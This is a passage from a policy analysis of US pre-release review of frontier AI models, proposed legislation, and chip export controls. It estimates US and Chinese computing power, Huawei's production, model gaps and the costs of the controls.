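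The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank, but some of Trump's former advisers agree with much of this. Dean Ball, who advised the administration on AI, called the system "informal" licensing with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. David Sacks warned in June that restricting access to the best American models would undermine Trump's own strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done.

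The GPT-5.6 release was close to licensing in practice, though the White House is right that no law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. OpenAI received the government's request within two weeks of seeing Commerce force a competitor's best models offline with a single letter, which made the request hard to refuse. OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the process, but it complied. The evidence on later releases is thinner, because it comes mostly from anonymous sources, and no developer is known to have tested the White House's claim by releasing a covered model over the government's objection.

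In some respects this is worse for companies than formal licensing. When BIS considers an export licence application, it has deadlines, other departments have a say, and the applicant gets a decision. A Canadian company left off the trusted partner list has none of these protections and may never learn why.

Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a published test would help developers train models to score just below the threshold. That doesn't justify hiding the criteria for choosing partners or the time limits. Secrecy also helps the largest companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). A coalition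 of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

### Proposals for a power to stop a release

Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to override the decision. The argument for this is strongest for models that could help people carry out serious attacks, since withdrawing a model after release may come too late. A voluntary system also fails if the developer of the most dangerous model declines to take part. The Congressional Research Service adds that the criteria could be too narrow, or the review too short to find the risks.

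The main objection is that American restrictions do not bind Chinese developers. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that, according to CNBC, had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks responded that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". Foreign customers waiting for an American model can use a Chinese one in the meantime. American companies probably lose few customers during a 13-day delay, but they could lose many more if the period reserved for trusted partners were open-ended. A statute could address this by setting a time limit and requiring officials to show that a release would add to the danger from models already available.

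Several proposals in Congress would put some form of review into law:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would create a federal framework for overseeing the most advanced models under civilian leadership. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors in the House, said this work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Nolan (2026).
- The AI Kill Switch Act is another early attempt to deal with restrictions on dangerous models, according to Conner, who described both bills as recently introduced.
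- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require developers to evaluate certain models before deploying them.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency and security testing, was still a discussion draft in July.

None of them appears to have become law by early December 2026, and the bills already introduced will lapse with the current Congress.

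## What the controls have achieved and what they have cost

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would have to compare China's AI industry with the one it would have had if American companies had been free to sell to it. They can only estimate what that industry would have looked like, using prices, sales figures and models of chip supply. China's actual industry is also hard to measure, because Chinese companies rarely disclose how many chips they hold, and smugglers and operators of foreign data centres have reasons to withhold information.

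### Computing power in China and the United States

According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of a little over 1 million. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, then converts them to H100 equivalents by comparing each chip's speed with an H100's.

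Official Chinese figures are similar. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a national capacity of 788 exaflops in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. An exaflop is a million trillion operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers. The market research firm IDC expected capacity to reach 1,037 exaflops, or about 1.05 million H100s, by the end of that year.

Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of this computing power, at least by rated speed. Yet an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market in 2025 at 55 per cent. Both can be true because the Nvidia chips that China could buy legally were slow. A report reposted on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, put H20 sales to China in 2024 at about 1 million, equivalent to only 150,000 H100s.

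The 5 per cent excludes both smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a range for smuggled chips that starts at 290,000. Before the remote access rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies would be able to rent the equivalent of about 1 million H100s abroad by the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. Kok and colleagues also cite an estimate that foreign data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the computing power available to Chinese companies. That share is consistent with the projection of 1 million if China now owns about 2 million H100-equivalents, which is plausible given Huawei's output this year. But the evidence on renting is thin. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) could narrow the amount only to between 670,000 and 9 million, and concluded that nobody outside the cloud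 companies knows.

Estimates of the American lead in computing power vary with what researchers count. The five largest American cloud companies own about 14 times as much computing power as all Chinese companies together. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution published in November 2026, puts the American lead at about seven times. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, models a gap of six or seven times for 2027 under looser policies. Rhodium, a research firm that specialises in China, compares chips installed in the United States with all the chips Chinese companies can use, wherever they are. This better measures what Chinese developers can do, but it relies on the weak figures for renting and smuggling.

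The difference is larger at individual sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia could support 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They based this on how much power its servers could draw, which they estimated by counting cooling units in satellite images. Horinger is probably one of the three largest AI data centres in China, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its capacity.

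China's shortage of buildings and electricity seems less severe than its shortage of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 in the United States. The US lead is a little over twofold in data-centre capacity and about sevenfold in AI computing, although the data-centre totals include ordinary servers.

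### How much of the gap the controls explain

Chinese companies would have had less computing power than American ones even without export controls, because they spend much less. Kyle Chan, a China specialist who testified to a House committee in April 2026, blamed both export controls and limited capital for the shortage. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the four biggest American spenders planned to invest $650 billion in 2026.

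AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tries to separate the two causes by estimating how much the controls raise prices. It estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60 per cent more for computing power than they would without the controls, so a fixed budget buys five-eighths as much. On that estimate, removing the controls would shrink a sevenfold gap to a little over fourfold, and money would explain most of the remaining gap. The effect of the controls is probably larger now, because the price premium has grown and some chips are unavailable at any price. Chinese companies might also have raised more money if they could have spent it on the best chips.

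The Institute for Progress modeled what China would buy if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip proposed for the Chinese market. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. With B30A sales, it would gain less than four times as much, and if every American chip company sold comparable products, China could gain slightly more than the United States.

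Those results depend on Beijing letting the chips in, and probably fewer than a tenth of the chips BIS had approved had reached the mainland by November. For much of 2026, then, Chinese import policy kept out more H200s than American export policy did. The chip rules still mattered because they barred Blackwell chips altogether. But a model that treats every permitted chip as delivered overstates what the rules prevent.

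### What Huawei can produce

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its output has grown quickly. A 2026 analysis by Epoch AI estimates that the company made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure is only 6 per cent.

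Epoch AI built up its estimate for 2026 from the memory that Huawei could obtain, rounded here to the nearest 10,000 chips.

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower than high-bandwidth memory (HBM), probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

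About a third of the chips therefore need foreign memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million HBM stacks before BIS restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The processors used to depend on foreign factories too. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, which it obtained through the deception that led to the foundry due diligence rule. Its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, now has to replace them. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC cannot easily catch up because it lacks the most advanced lithography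 machines, which print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept them from China since 2019.

Researchers disagree about whether SMIC also limits the number of chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, three times what Huawei would need to make millions of dies. But Huawei's AI chips compete for those wafers with phone chips and with chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and that DeepSeek and others face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Memory still looks like the tighter limit, since Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM.

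Huawei's chips are better at running finished models than their speed alone suggests. Huawei's 950DT has half the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers but similar memory bandwidth. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two deliver about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, though there is little public evidence on how well its largest systems perform.

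The rules on equipment, memory and foreign factories limit Huawei's production. The ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China does not limit that production, and it brings Huawei customers. Huawei's own choices are the best guide to what it would have done without the production controls. TSMC made Huawei's AI processors before the 2020 rule, and Huawei kept using TSMC dies and Korean memory for as long as it could get them.

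### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index and measures how long Chinese developers take to match each American advance. Since 2023 the delay has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. In a separate comparison in May 2026, it found that the best models with published weights, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The difference in their scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

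Other measures make the gap look smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. But a small difference in score can still take months to close. Developers' own tests are even less reliable. Moonshot chose the 35 benchmarks in its published results for Kimi K3, which, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), showed the model beating Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. In November, Wang estimated the gap at six to nine months.

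None of these figures shows a clear break when BIS tightened its rules. One reason is that Chinese developers could lawfully use strong chips for most of the period. They bought H800s until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and rented better chips abroad until November 2026. Another is that followers need less computing power than leaders, because they can read published research, skip experiments others have already tried, and train on the answers of American models.

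A rough calculation indicates how much the controls might matter. Epoch AI has previously estimated that the computing power behind leading models grows four- or fivefold a year, and that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these amount to about a 12-fold annual increase in effective computing power. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the computing power would be about nine months behind, close to the observed gap. The 60 per cent price premium on its own would account for only two or three months. The calculation assumes that Chinese and American developers are equally skilled and use their chips in the same way, so it shows only the likely size of the effect.

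Chinese executives say the shortage is real. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors on 18 November that reduced access to advanced chips could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Both were speaking to shareholders, who dislike such news, so their statements are more credible than complaints to a government would be.

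The remote access rule should be a better test than any earlier control, because it threatens nearly a third of China's supply at once. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. However, American developers are also working harder to stop distillation, which means copying models through their answers. If the gap widens in 2027, researchers will find it hard to tell how much of the change came from chips.

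### The DeepSeek debate

The best-known test case came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model at the time. DeepSeek had built it on V3, whose main training run on 2,048 H800s would have cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. The figure excludes research, failed experiments and the cost of owning the chips. Investors were still alarmed, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

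Critics concluded that the controls had failed, or had even helped China by forcing its engineers to be efficient. DeepSeek's engineers did find clever ways to work around the slow connections between H800 chips. If scarcity leads engineers to develop methods that spread to every Chinese developer, restricting chips may achieve little.

Defenders reply that the H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it, and that DeepSeek exposed a loophole in the October 2022 thresholds, which BIS closed a year later. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also faults American officials for acting slowly, and adds that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A good laboratory can gather 2,000 chips for one model, but it needs many more to run experiments and serve millions of users, and so do its competitors. American developers can also use DeepSeek's methods on larger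 clusters.

The defenders have the stronger argument, at least about R1. It was trained on chips that the rules allowed, so it shows little about what stricter rules would do. DeepSeek's later experience also supports the defenders. The company went back to Nvidia chips after it tried to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips and, according to Epoch AI, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand.

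But R1 did show that a lead in chips does not guarantee a long lead in models, and some officials had hoped for a lead of more than a few months. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that controls can at best slow China. Even that would require the United States to prevent large-scale smuggling and keep Huawei and SMIC from offering a real alternative to Nvidia.

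### What American companies have lost

Nvidia's losses are easiest to see in 2025. Besides the $4.5 billion write-off, the company told investors that the H20 order had stopped $2.5 billion of sales in one quarter and would cost about $8 billion in the next. Jensen Huang said at the time that the Chinese market for AI chips could soon be worth $50 billion a year. (Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive 11 days after his resignation.)

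These figures overstate the cost if Nvidia could sell the same production elsewhere. Nvidia reported record revenue of $57 billion in the quarter to late October 2025, 62 per cent more than a year earlier, despite almost no H20 sales. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that while chips are scarce, each one that goes to China leaves one fewer for American and allied buyers. The long-term loss could be more serious, because Chinese customers who have rewritten their software for Huawei may not return when chips are plentiful. Nobody can reliably estimate those future sales.

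The AI boom has helped other suppliers less. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (Crosignani and colleagues, 2024) compared the share prices of American companies that supplied newly restricted Chinese firms with those of similar companies that did not. The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 per cent further around the announcements, a combined loss of some $130 billion, and the suppliers generally failed to find replacement customers. This method gives a better counterfactual than a company's own estimate, because the comparison group shows what would probably have happened without the restrictions. But it mostly captures controls on named Chinese companies, and it measures the losses investors expected. Makers of chipmaking equipment are also exposed. Applied Materials expected the affiliates rule to cut its sales by $600 million in its 2026 financial year, before BIS suspended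 the rule.

### Whether foreign buyers have turned elsewhere

There is little sign so far that foreign governments have replaced American AI chips with Chinese ones. Huawei cannot meet demand in China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national system with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but the ministry withdrew the statement within a day.

Many governments want "sovereign" AI, or systems under their own control, and the American rules are one reason. CNAS (2025) noted that the Diffusion Rule, though abandoned, had shown other countries that Washington was able and willing to cut off their computing power. But most sovereign projects still buy American hardware. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that it expected more than $20 billion from sovereign AI that year, over twice the previous year's figure. These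 countries have reduced their dependence on American cloud companies more than on American chips.

Buyers have more choice in models, and more reason to use it since the June 2026 shutdown. Chinese open models run well on Nvidia hardware, so American chips and cloud services abroad help them spread, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. A country can buy all its chips from the United States and still build its public services on a Chinese model. Chip export controls do not address this, and the models' price and openness would attract users in any case.

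### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Huang and others argue that the controls will eventually defeat themselves by pushing Chinese companies to make the chips they used to buy. Huang has said that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market for advanced chips before the controls. Its reported share for 2025 was 55 per cent. Huawei's output of Ascend chips has roughly tripled in two years, from about 507,000 in 2024. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip industry* (Cao, 2026) describes Chinese technology companies turning to custom chips for particular tasks.

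The counterargument is that Beijing had decided on self-sufficiency long before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and the widely reported goal of its 2015 Made in China 2025 plan was to make 70 per cent of the country's chips at home by 2025. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* argues that Western companies that entered the Chinese market have repeatedly passed on their technology and then lost out to local rivals. Beijing also blocked most imports of the H200, a chip its own companies badly wanted, which supports the claim that it was already set on self-sufficiency. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China seemed willing to accept shortages to build up its own suppliers.

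China's commitment to domestic chips clearly predates the controls, but the controls have strengthened it. The third round of the chip fund, in May 2024, was worth 344 billion yuan, about two and a half times the first. More importantly, the controls changed what private companies wanted. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to put up with worse chips for the sake of a national plan. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who expect the latest restrictions to hurt Chinese developers in the short term but again strengthen the push for domestic chips.

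Demand for Chinese chips does not by itself increase their supply, however. Much of Huawei's growth came from foreign dies and memory, and only about 240,000 of its chips this year will use Chinese HBM. The equipment and memory controls limit how fast Chinese suppliers can respond to the demand that the chip controls create. A ban on chip sales is therefore riskier if the United States and its allies let the equipment controls weaken. Epoch AI estimates that even if Chinese memory production grows very quickly, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

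Rhodium Group projects that the American lead over China in computing power would double to 12 times in 2027 if Washington strictly enforced the controls on chip renting and smuggling and issued no more H200 licences. Under the same policy, the lead in 2030 would be 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or five times if it grows fast. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the lead in 2030 would be between three and five times.
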